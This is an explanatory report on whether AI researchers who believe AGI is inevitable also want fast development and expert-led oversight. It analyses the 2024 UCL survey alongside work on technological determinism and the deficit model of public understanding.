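# Do AI researchers who think AGI is inevitable also want it built fast and overseen by experts?

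## What it means to call AGI inevitable, and what else the question involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Some AI researchers think AGI is inevitable and others do not, and social scientists have begun to ask what else divides the two groups. They ask whether the researchers who think AGI is inevitable also want AI development to go as fast as possible, and whether they expect it to do more good than harm. They also ask whether these researchers would leave oversight to scientists and the companies that build AI, with regulators and ordinary citizens in a minor role.

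Most of the evidence comes from a survey of 4,260 researchers that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 51% agreed with the statement "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% answered "neither". In this report, "believers" are those who agreed and "non-believers" are those who disagreed.

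The answer matters because researchers influence both the technology and what governments hear about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement in which prominent AI researchers warned of human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed initiatives on the global governance of AI, presenting them as a response to that warning. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the episode to show how readily political leaders defer to AI experts. They find the deference reasonable, since no regulation will work without the companies and the scientific bodies, and most of the public knows little about how the systems work. But they object that Guterres treated a divided field as if it had one opinion. They add that disagreements over whether AGI will transform society depend more on beliefs about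 history and technological change than on technical knowledge.

If researchers who believe AGI is inevitable usually also want it built quickly and under expert control, a government that asks them for a forecast may get a political preference along with it. It is less certain how much influence that preference has. O'Donovan and colleagues started from the hypothesis that researchers can steer AI, but they concede that private capital and national security may outweigh researchers' influence. About three quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while a few very large companies control the most advanced models.

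### Four things the sentence can mean

The UCL team did not define AGI for respondents because the term is so contested. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a much smaller survey of 51 experts, opened by defining it as systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The same paper acknowledges in a footnote that there is no generally accepted definition, and cites two from OpenAI alone: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", from its charter, and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", from a later text. A program that beat everyone at written exams but could not run a warehouse might meet one of these definitions and not another. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term was supposed to give researchers a common goal but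 has mired the field in controversy.

The word "inevitable" causes at least as much trouble. In its weakest sense, it means only that AGI is possible in principle. Someone who believes human thought is a physical process may see no reason why a machine could not do the same, and may call AGI inevitable on that basis alone. Fisher and Severini cite two philosophers who dispute even this claim, John Searle and Colin McGinn, who hold that intelligence arises only from biological evolution and may be out of reach for anything else. But even if AGI is possible, it may never be built, just as engineers could in principle build a city on the seabed but may never do so.

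A more demanding reading is that AGI will come some day if research continues. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons this way about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. As Fisher and Severini summarise him, he thinks it will come if present trends in technology continue and it turns out to be feasible, and he considers both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), a news report on the UCL survey, used this conditional reading without saying so when it reported that half the respondents held that AI *research* will inevitably lead to AGI. That differs from the claim on the questionnaire, because a ban, a war or a collapse in funding could stop the research without making Tech Brew's version false.

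The unconditional reading is that AGI will come whatever anyone does. Fisher and Severini attribute this view to Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 declared a technological "singularity" (roughly, a point past which machine intelligence drives change beyond human understanding) to be inevitable. They also attribute it to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Two arguments support it. One is that computer hardware improved exponentially for decades, that technology as a whole follows the same pattern, and that the pattern will continue. The other, which Vinge added in 1993, is that the competitive advantage of building a superintelligent machine first would be so great that somebody will always try.

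The Guardian column *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) describes a competitive argument that circulates in AI companies, which holds that AGI is too useful not to build and that if we hold back, someone less responsible will build it. The column also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", which treats possibility as enough to make a technology happen. The column replies that technology results from human choices, and cites recombinant DNA, where biologists in the 1970s first banned and then regulated their own experiments. This precedent shows that people can set the pace and terms of a technology, which counts against a strict belief in inevitability. It does not show anyone giving up a valuable technology, since the experiments did go ahead under rules.

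Fisher and Severini have a better objection, I think one that survives whatever happens to AI in the next few years.

Being certain of AGI requires being certain that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people would recognise it, that the historical process will stay much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To some critics, confidence in all of that looks more like faith than science. They also note that the belief can help make itself true, because companies and states that think AGI is coming anyway will race to build it first, and the race will bring it about. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related political argument, that talk of approaching AGI makes the industry's present course look like the only one.

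Some people also take "inevitable" to mean "soon". Nothing in the UCL statement supports that, and Tech Brew pointed out that the question gave no timeline. But the two ideas often appear together in public debate, and a respondent in a hurry may not separate them. Anyone who thinks AGI is inevitable must also think it is possible, but a person can expect AGI within five years at current spending without thinking it inevitable, because they may believe that a treaty between two governments would prevent it.

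Two survey respondents could both agree that AGI is inevitable but share few other views about it. One, a university theorist, believes that brains are machines and that engineers will eventually match them, perhaps in 2150, and she would welcome a long delay. The other, an engineer at an AI company, believes that AGI is four years away and that no law could hold it back. A third respondent, who expects AGI by 2030 unless governments step in, may well disagree that it is inevitable because of that condition. He would then count as a non-believer, although he expects AGI much sooner than the theorist does.

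### Forecasts, probabilities and wishes

A person can therefore believe that AGI is inevitable without predicting when it will arrive. Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than he was of the route to it, which he called unpredictable and "not important". Forecasters, by contrast, commit to a year, often without any view on whether people could prevent the event.

Calling AGI inevitable means giving it a probability of 100%. Someone who puts the chance of AGI this century at 85% has no obvious answer to choose, because "agree" overstates their view and "neither" understates it. People in this position will choose different answers, and the published percentages do not record which they chose.

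Believing that AGI is inevitable is also separate from approving of it. People regard ageing as inevitable and still spend heavily on slowing it. Fisher and Severini find that the writers and executives who take AGI's arrival for granted disagree openly over whether it will be a blessing or a curse. According to the Guardian column, Altman and the heads of the other leading laboratories are among those who think extinction is a real possibility. To learn whether people who believe AGI is inevitable tend to approve of it, researchers have to ask them.

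### Determinism, expert control and the public

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, separates a law-like form, in which machines drive social change in predictable ways, from a normative form, in which technology advances unchecked because societies neglect to scrutinize it politically. Historians of technology have seriously weakened the case for the law-like form, but the normative form is harder to refute because it describes a habit that people could drop.

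Expert-led governance is oversight of AI mainly by the companies that build it and by scientists. Oversight can also come from national regulators, which can make binding rules and fine those who break them; from international bodies, which can coordinate governments; and from citizens, through elections, consultations and assemblies. Real arrangements mix all of these, and someone who wants companies to take responsibility can also want a strict regulator.

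Dotson connects determinism with this kind of rule. If technology evolves by itself and is the source of well-being, government's remaining task is to supply the conditions for the next stage and help citizens adjust. This leaves less room for political choice and lets the people who manage the technology present their decisions as the outcome of a rational process. His example is American farming, where the language of "agribusiness" in the mid-twentieth century made centralised, industrial agriculture look like the next step of progress and drew attention away from the policies that favoured it. His argument draws on history and theory, and it concerns citizens and officials more than scientists. Determinism can also leave people feeling helpless. *Scary Robots* analyses answers from members of the public who felt they had no control over AI's development, some of whom gave determinist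 reasons. Of the four readings of "AGI is inevitable", only the unconditional one is plainly determinist.

The deficit model is the assumption that the public distrusts a technology because it does not understand it. Scientists and policymakers have often explained mistrust this way, but O'Donovan and colleagues, citing earlier social research, call the explanation flawed. A person may understand a technology well and still distrust the company that sells it. The model matters for oversight because people who accept it will tend to think the public should be taught about a technology before getting a vote on it.

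The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the 2024 survey, lists among its main findings a "sense of technological inevitability" and a tendency among researchers towards the deficit model. Both findings come from the same 4,260 people, but those who hold one view may not hold the other. Finding out whether the views go together requires comparing each person's answers.

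### How to read the answers

The UCL statement on AGI is an agree-disagree item, which respondents rate on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Analysts usually add mild and strong agreement together, so the two count equally. The format is quick to answer and makes groups easy to compare, but it doesn't record respondents' reasons, and some people agree with statements regardless of their content.

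A cross-tabulation groups respondents by their answer to one question, then counts each group's answers to another. The figures here are for an invented survey of 1,000 people.

| View on AGI | Wants the fastest development | Neither | Opposes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Believers | 200 | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Answered "neither" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Non-believers | 25 | 75 | 150 | 250 |
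| All | 275 | 325 | 400 | 1,000 |

In this table, 40% of believers (200 of 500) want the fastest development, compared with 10% of non-believers (25 of 250). Believers are four times as likely to want speed, but most of them do not want it. Believers also make up 73% of the people who want speed (200 of 275, in the first column), which a careless writer could misreport as "most believers want speed".

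Tech Brew reported that 29% of all respondents to the UCL survey favoured the fastest possible development, and that those who believed AGI is inevitable were more likely to do so. Since these believers were 51% of the sample, a majority of them could have favoured it only if they made up nearly nine in ten of its supporters.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the difference between the groups on speed statistically significant, which means that chance would rarely produce a gap that large if the groups thought alike. In a sample of thousands, even a modest gap can be statistically significant. We also can't tell from the test why the gap exists. A third factor, such as working for an AI company, could push both answers in the same direction.

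Three explanations of the pattern are worth testing. The first is that belief in inevitability, a wish for speed and trust in experts belong to one outlook, in which technology advances whatever people choose and experts should manage it. The second is that expecting AGI gives a researcher reason to want caution and outside oversight, so researchers who share the belief can want opposite things. The third is that the correlation may come from vague questions, from who chose to answer them, or from a general optimism about AI that affects every answer.

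## What the University College London survey found

No list of AI researchers existed for the UCL survey to use, so O'Donovan and colleagues made their own from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They gathered 43,325 articles submitted between 1 January 2020 and 23 February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. From the articles' 165,226 different authors, the team picked 99,516 at random and emailed each an invitation and up to two reminders. They did not pay participants.

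The resulting list is broader than the phrase "AI researcher" suggests. One paper in four years was enough to qualify, and the list includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The team also invited every author of a paper, while a similar survey had invited only the author who handles correspondence. A doctor who helped with a single article on using AI to read X-rays could therefore be invited along with an engineer at a leading AI company. Still, 75% of those who replied said their job mostly involves AI, and another 20% said it somewhat does.

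The questionnaire was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started it and 5,318 (5.3%) finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of people who started the questionnaire rather than the share who finished. It kept completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, and gives no other reason for excluding the remaining 1,058.

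Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or the public sector, so companies employed less than 23% of the sample. Men made up 81% of respondents and women 18%, and 71% had a PhD. Among the 3,765 people who named the country they work in, 25% named the United States, 11% the United Kingdom and 8% China. According to the paper, 29% lived in European Union countries and 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries. The questionnaire was available only in English, which may have kept some researchers from taking part. The 2026 paper does not report how belief in inevitability varied by country, employer or gender, any of which could matter to the third explanation.

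The team ran the survey in the summer of 2024. As Tech Brew pointed out, this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Some of the researchers surveyed will have changed their minds since.

### The overall answers

| Subject | In favour | In between | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is inevitable | 51% agree | 25% neither | 24% disagree |
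| AI should be developed as quickly as possible | 29% agree | about 31% | about 40% disagree |
| AI's benefits against its risks | 54% more benefits | 33% equal | 9% more risks |

The figures on speed, and the separate figures for "more benefits" and "equal", come from Tech Brew's account of the 2025 report. The 31% in the middle of the speed row is what remains after subtracting the other two answers from 100%.

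Although 51% of respondents thought AGI inevitable, only 29% supported developing it as fast as possible, and more people opposed this than supported it. Some respondents who thought AGI inevitable therefore didn't support building it as fast as possible. This rules out the strictest version of the first explanation, in which the two beliefs always come together, but they may still tend to.

Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, in which 57% of the public thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Among researchers, 87% thought so. The gap was widest on whether AI would have a positive impact on people's lives. Of the public, 36% did not believe it would, while fewer than 1% of researchers agreed with a similar statement.

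But many researchers who viewed AI favourably did not want it rushed. Since 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks and only 29% wanted the fastest development, at least 25% of all respondents saw a net benefit but did not want the fastest development. That is nearly half of those who saw a net benefit, and the share would be higher if anyone wanted the fastest development while thinking the benefits and risks equal.

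### How many believers can want speed

O'Donovan and colleagues write that researchers who view AGI as inevitable are "much more likely" to think AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The percentages for the two groups appear only in a chart, so only the direction of the link and its statistical significance can be confirmed here.

With roughly 2,170 believers and 1,020 non-believers in the sample, a gap of three or four percentage points would pass the usual test of statistical significance. "Much more likely" suggests a bigger gap, but that is the researchers' description, not a measurement.

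The overall totals do put a limit on the answer. Call the share of believers who want speed *b*, and the share of everyone else who wants it *r*. "Everyone else" means the non-believers together with those who answered "neither", who make up 49% of the sample. The two groups have to add up to the 29% who supported speed:

0.51 × *b* + 0.49 × *r* = 0.29

If nobody outside the believers wanted AGI built fast, *r* would be zero and *b* would be 0.29 ÷ 0.51, or about 57%. That is the highest value *b* can have given the totals, because any support from other respondents would lower it.

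| Support for speed among everyone else | Support for speed among believers |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 57% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 15% | 42% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 29% | 29% |

The bottom row shows the case of no link, which the UCL result rules out. The top row is very hard to believe, because it requires that none of the about 2,090 people who did not call AGI inevitable supported fast development. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still want better tools for diagnosing cancer as soon as possible. The rows in between are illustrative assumptions. A majority of the people who called AGI inevitable could want speed only if support among everyone else were 7% or lower.

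In the row where 20% of everyone else wants AGI built fast, 38% of the respondents who think AGI is inevitable (about 820 people) would want this too, and they would supply about two thirds of all the support for it. Yet more than six in ten of the respondents who think AGI is inevitable (about 1,350 people) would not support building it fast.

Between 15% and 29% of the whole sample both thought AGI was inevitable and wanted it built fast. The upper limit is the 29% who supported speed overall. The lower limit is 29% of the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable, because that group supported speed more often than other respondents did. The first explanation describes an outlook that also includes trust in expert control, so the share of researchers who hold all of it may be smaller still.

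The totals don't show how many believers *opposed* fast development. About 40% of respondents did, and in principle it is possible that none of them thought AGI inevitable. Believers who didn't support fast development may have disagreed with the statement or only answered "neither". This matters for the second explanation, which needs believers who actively want caution, not just ones with no strong feelings about speed.

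### Whether believers expect more good than harm

The published evidence on benefits and risks is weaker. Tech Brew reports that people who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks, but gives no percentages or significance test. The 2026 paper does not report the comparison.

Of all respondents, 54% saw more benefits than risks. Believers held this view more often than everyone else, so the share among them must be above 54%, meaning a majority of believers expected a net benefit. On speed, by contrast, a majority among believers is barely possible.

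Tech Brew's report doesn't show whether believers differed from everyone else on this question. If 58% of believers saw more benefits than risks, the totals imply that about 50% of everyone else did, and the two groups would look much alike. If 70% of believers did, the figure for everyone else would be about 37%, and the two groups would differ quite sharply.

It is also unclear what respondents had in mind, because the question concerned AI as a whole. When the team asked about particular benefits, the top choices were access to education (75%), making jobs easier (72%), access to healthcare (57%) and help with household tasks (55%). The leading harms were false information (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). None of these benefits or harms requires AGI. A researcher who expects AGI to arrive eventually and dreads it would still count as a believer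 who sees more benefits than risks if they expected ordinary AI to do enough good in schools and hospitals.

### What each group worries about

The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The researchers tried to sort the answers with topic-modelling software, but this failed, so they did it by hand. One of them drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team settled on 51. They assigned up to three categories to answers that raised more than one worry. Karanam, who did most of this work, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

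The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent loss, accounted for 3.4%. Three worries differed clearly between believers and non-believers.

| Main worry | Believers | Non-believers | All respondents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existential risk / alignment | 5% | 1% | 3.4% / 4.0% |
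| Hype | 2% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% | 4.0% |

"Alignment" here means making sure that AI pursues human values and stays under human control. The slash in that row is in the paper, which leaves unclear whether the 5% and 1% apply to existential risk and alignment separately or combined. They probably apply to each separately, because the two categories account for 3.4% and 4.0% of all answers. Those overall figures would be too high if 5% and 1% were combined totals, unless most people who raised one also raised the other.

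Chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences. Under rough assumptions about group sizes, the gap on existential risk is about five times the difference chance would typically produce, and the gap on hype is about nine times that difference. The paper gives the privacy gap a p-value of .00002, meaning that if the groups did not really differ, a gap that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The paper reports the same value for two unrelated differences between company and university researchers, so it may be safer to read it as "very small" than as exact.

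Believers were several times as likely as non-believers to name extinction or loss of control as their greatest fear, which suggests that they are not simply enthusiastic about AGI. But about 95% of believers wrote about something else, so those who named these fears can't account for most of the believers who did not support building AGI fast.

The 5% figure probably misses some people with similar fears. One respondent wrote "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team classified the answer under general safety, not existential risk. Other categories covered advanced AI and the disempowerment of humans. Adding these three categories to existential risk and alignment gives at most 12% of answers. Even if all of those answers came from believers, they would represent under a quarter of believers.

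The survey asked researchers for their one greatest worry, so the 3.4% is the share who ranked existential risk above everything else. The share who take the risk seriously could be larger, because someone who put election disinformation first and extinction a close second would not be counted.

The difference on hype is the largest of the three and perhaps the least surprising. People who doubt that AGI is coming will naturally see many claims about it as exaggerated, so their worry about hype is nearly the same opinion. The privacy result is more surprising, because believing that AGI is inevitable doesn't explain why someone would worry more about personal data. O’Donovan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that how people imagine the future shapes their present concerns, though they accept that the test can't establish a cause. A difference in jobs or countries between the groups could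 produce the same result.

### Who should be responsible for safe use

On oversight the UCL survey had a good question to borrow. *How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, covers 4,010 adults in Britain whom the institutes surveyed in November and December 2022 and reported on in 2023. It asked who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, and offered these answers:

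- an independent regulator
- the government
- international standards bodies
- a separate oversight committee that includes citizens
- the firms that develop AI
- organisations that use AI, such as businesses and public services
- scientists at universities and research institutes

Someone who wants expert-led governance would choose the developers or the scientists from this list, while someone who wants outside control would choose the regulator, the government or the committee with citizens on it. The most common choice among the British public was an independent regulator, at 41%. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% wanted the companies developing AI to be responsible, compared with 17% of people over 55.

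The UCL team took some of its questions from this survey, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation lists a disagreement between researchers and the public over responsibility for safe use among the main findings. Its published summary does not include percentages or the answer researchers preferred. They may have preferred companies or scientists, which would fit the idea of experts who trust experts, but they may equally have preferred international bodies or put more weight on the organisations that use AI.

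None of these accounts confirms whether believers and non-believers answered the question about safe use differently. The 2026 paper leaves out that question, the Centre's summary mentions no link between it and AGI, and Tech Brew reports links only with speed and benefits. These omissions are not evidence that no link exists, but citing the UCL survey for the claim that believers want expert control goes beyond what these accounts establish.

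The paper does report answers to some related questions. Two thirds of researchers thought that those who create an AI system should be responsible for its real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because the developers of a technology have often found it easy to blame its users. But people can be held responsible for a technology without being in charge of overseeing it. For example, a car maker can be liable for faulty brakes while a government agency sets the safety standards. A researcher who agreed with the statement might want companies to supervise themselves or might want courts to punish them.

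Other answers suggest more clearly that respondents did not want to leave AI to the companies. A majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train AI models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some constraint, such as requiring creators' permission or letting them opt out. University and company researchers did not differ significantly on this question. Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

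We can infer something about believers from the totals, even without a breakdown. If "almost all" means at least nine in ten, then at most 10% of the sample did not agree that regulators should pay attention to AI's effects on different groups. Even if they were all believers, they would make up only a fifth of believers, so at least four in five believers agreed. The same arithmetic gives a weaker result for training data, where at most about half of believers could have wanted companies to use any public material freely.

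These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers don't want regulators involved. They don't rule out a milder preference for expert control, because a person can easily agree that a regulator should *consider* something while still wanting companies to make the important decisions.

### What researchers think of the public

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary also gives no percentage for its finding on the deficit model. In *What Do You Think About AI?*, a news feature in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts researchers' belief in that model with her institute's research, in which people understood what AI might mean for society without needing to know the technical details.

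The 2022 public survey partly supports her. Nine in ten British adults thought that AI for detecting cancer was beneficial, but 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, and 47% worried that nobody would know who was responsible for a mistake. These are sensible concerns about hospitals, and learning about machine learning would not necessarily remove them. People also worried most about private companies developing such a tool (61%) and much less about universities. Someone who feared AI only out of ignorance would have less reason to care who made it.

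Researchers are, however, partly right about gaps in public knowledge. In the follow-up survey of 3,513 people in November 2024, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that organisations might use AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Modhvadia considers that figure low for a use of AI that affects people's lives so much. But these gaps may not be the cause of distrust, since people who learned more about automated welfare decisions might well trust them less.

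The 2026 paper reports responses to three statements: that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, that computer scientists are best placed to understand them, and that the public worries too much about them. Company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. Answers to the other two statements were similar across sectors. The text does not give the overall level of agreement with any of the three.

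These statements mean different things. Someone who thinks most people misunderstand the risks may believe that the public worries too little. Someone can also think computer scientists understand the risks best and still want other people to make the decisions. Similarly, most of us think engineers know more than we do about bridges, but few of us want construction firms to write the building code.

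Politicians hold similar views of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the report on the follow-up survey, quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, saying that too often in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". Someone can say this without believing that AGI is inevitable, which is a reason not to assume that people who accept the deficit model also believe in inevitability.

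The Centre also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Upstream decisions settle what researchers study, what data they collect and what they build, while downstream decisions come later and are about how people use the finished product. A citizens' panel that helped choose which medical problems an AI laboratory should work on would be upstream. A panel that advised a hospital on whether to adopt the laboratory's software would be downstream, and by then much of what mattered to patients might already have been decided.

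This UCL finding comes closest to a preference for expert control, because it leaves the early choices to people inside the field. But it may be narrower than it sounds. UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want*, a proposal for a conference panel about the wider project, describes the UCL survey as covering researchers' views on including the public *in their work*. Reluctance to do that is weak evidence about who researchers think should govern the industry. A biologist, for example, may not want a citizens' panel to design her experiments but still support a strict regulator that can stop them.

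Nearly a quarter of the open answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after AI leaves the laboratory. Karanam notes that this matches recent calls from technology enthusiasts to regulate the use of AI but not its development. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how the results are used. They add that other answers, including those raising concerns about training data, count against this reading because respondents did not treat the technology as morally neutral.

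The imbalance is even clearer in the rarer worries. About fifty times as many researchers chose poor public understanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4% of those who answered, or about 200 people) as chose the lack of public involvement in governing AI (0.1%, or about four people). The question asked for only one worry, so many more may care about public involvement without ranking it first.

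The UCL team collected the data needed to check whether the researchers who hold the deficit model are the same ones who think AGI is inevitable. It treated inevitability, the deficit model and optimism as separate variables, alongside gender and employer, when it tested which attitudes went with which worries. The 2026 paper reports how belief in inevitability relates to people's worries and to their wish for speed, but not how it relates to the deficit model or to optimism.

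## The view that inevitability, speed and expert control form one outlook

A researcher who thinks AGI is inevitable might, for connected reasons, also want AI developed as quickly as possible and oversight left to companies and scientists. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, slowing down seems to do harm and bring no lasting benefit, because patients wait longer for new medicines or a less careful rival takes the lead. Somebody will also have to make decisions about the technology as it develops, and the people who understand it seem the obvious choice.

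### People who argue this way themselves

The start-up Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, has published an unusually frank defence of the first two steps, inevitability and speed. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI systems able to do entire jobs without human help "will inevitably be created". They write about automation rather than AGI, but a machine that could do every job would meet most definitions of AGI.

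Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on historical evidence. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible. They add that societies manage to give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. A country can restrict nuclear power because it can burn coal or gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many states built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they reply that it would take many decades to give anyone a real advantage.

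The essay explicitly calls for accelerating the inevitable, but it doesn't base this on inevitability alone. It concedes that people may be able to delay AI or regulate its use, and argues separately that full automation would be good for us, bringing material abundance and cures that greatly extend lives. Keller, who describes himself as more of a technodeterminist than most, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay defends inevitability at length but supports the benefits of automation with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence. That is a serious gap, because the case for speed depends on those benefits.

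Barnett and colleagues take no position on oversight and express no preference among companies, scientists, regulators and voters. A reader might guess that they would trust companies like their own, because the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) has a different emphasis. In the long passages that cgeosoft (2024) reproduces under the same title, Altman twice calls the coming changes "unstoppable". He predicts that progress will accelerate as smart machines help people make smarter ones, but he asks governments to prepare for this and doesn't ask anyone to speed it up. He would tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to citizens through a national fund, with a constitutional amendment to stop people from "voting themselves more money". He thus gives elected politicians a large role but trusts voters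 only up to a point. His proposal is about distributing the wealth from AI and doesn't address who should supervise the technology.

Altman has also rejected the future that Mechanize wants. Reece (2026) quotes an article in which Altman and his OpenAI colleague Jakub Pachocki write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," and call it dangerous. Calling a future unwanted implies that people have some choice about it, so Altman's "unstoppable" can't mean that every detail is settled.

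OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is the most useful text on the third step, expert control. The company says that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If this is right, outsiders cannot learn some of what they would need to know to keep AI safe, and slowing down the leading laboratories might slow down safety research too. This is a reasonable argument for giving the builders a large role, but it doesn't depend on inevitability, since it would be just as reasonable if AGI were merely likely.

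A reader could assemble the whole outlook from these texts, but none of them sets it out from start to finish.

### Closing the question of whether to build it

Social scientists attribute the connection to how people use the word "inevitable" more than to logic. Once everyone accepts that a technology is coming, nobody has to ask whether to build it. The remaining questions are about testing it and managing its release, which sound like work for specialists.

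In her 2008 handbook chapter *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, Sally Wyatt calls one version of this "justificatory" determinism. A typical case is the employer who tells staff that new technology leaves no choice but to reorganise and cut jobs. This makes the employer's decision look like something that simply happened. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) connects determinism in company mergers with "discursive closure", ways of talking that shut down a discussion before people can object.

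The political scientists Fisher and Severini find something similar in Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and sometimes attributes it to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters greatly for politics because a government can change incentives through taxes and liability laws, but can't change the nature of technology.

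Fisher and Severini also describe how a belief of this kind can acquire scientific authority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini think the experts' forecasts probably reflected those same arguments, in which case the surveys made a philosophical assumption look like a technical finding.

A recent dispute about OpenAI fits the pattern fairly well. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* that the company wants the world to prepare for superintelligence by rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In their view, society would have to adapt while the companies carried on much as before.

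But people can treat the question of whether to build AI as settled and still not want to leave the remaining decisions to experts. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* argues that if we treat AI as out of control, we have little left to ask for except guardrails. Guardrails can be rules that a government imposes on companies. The article discusses the American senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in a 2025 video that AI could wipe out the working class, and he clearly does not support self-regulation.

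The label "technological determinism" needs some care, because agreeing with one survey statement about AGI does not commit a researcher to a theory of history. *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong* describes the term as one of many academic insults for conditions that people supposedly have without knowing it.

### Who is most certain

Two older ideas from the sociology of science concern how certainty varies with distance from the work. Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles and found that the engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses and doubted their accuracy. Officials who supported the missile programme but relied on other people's measurements had fewer doubts. People hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon were more doubtful than those officials. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty,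 plotted against distance from the work, dips in the middle.

Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he summed up a related pattern as "distance lends enchantment". People in the laboratory see how many judgement calls go into a result. These details get left out as people pass the result on, so it looks more certain to those who were never there.

Applied to AI, both ideas suggest that investors, executives and enthusiastic users may believe in AGI more firmly than the people who train the models. That would be a problem for the argument for expert control, because the most confident people would not be those with the most direct knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues claim that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment" and that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, but they give little evidence for this. They asked how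 much each respondent's job involves AI, but do not report whether people whose jobs mostly involve it were less certain than the others.

A further difficulty is that MacKenzie and Collins were writing about claims that somebody could in principle check, such as a missile's accuracy. Nobody has direct experience of AGI, so it isn't obvious who counts as close to it.

### Coming to approve of what seems certain

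Another possible link between believing in AGI and wanting it is psychological. People sometimes start to approve of things they think will happen anyway, even without an argument for them.

Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave just under 300 people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win, and asked how desirable each presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a presidency more desirable when they had read that it was more likely, even if they opposed the candidate. People with no party allegiance did not show the effect, perhaps because they cared less about the result. In a second study, students who read about possible changes in tuition fees reacted in much the same way.

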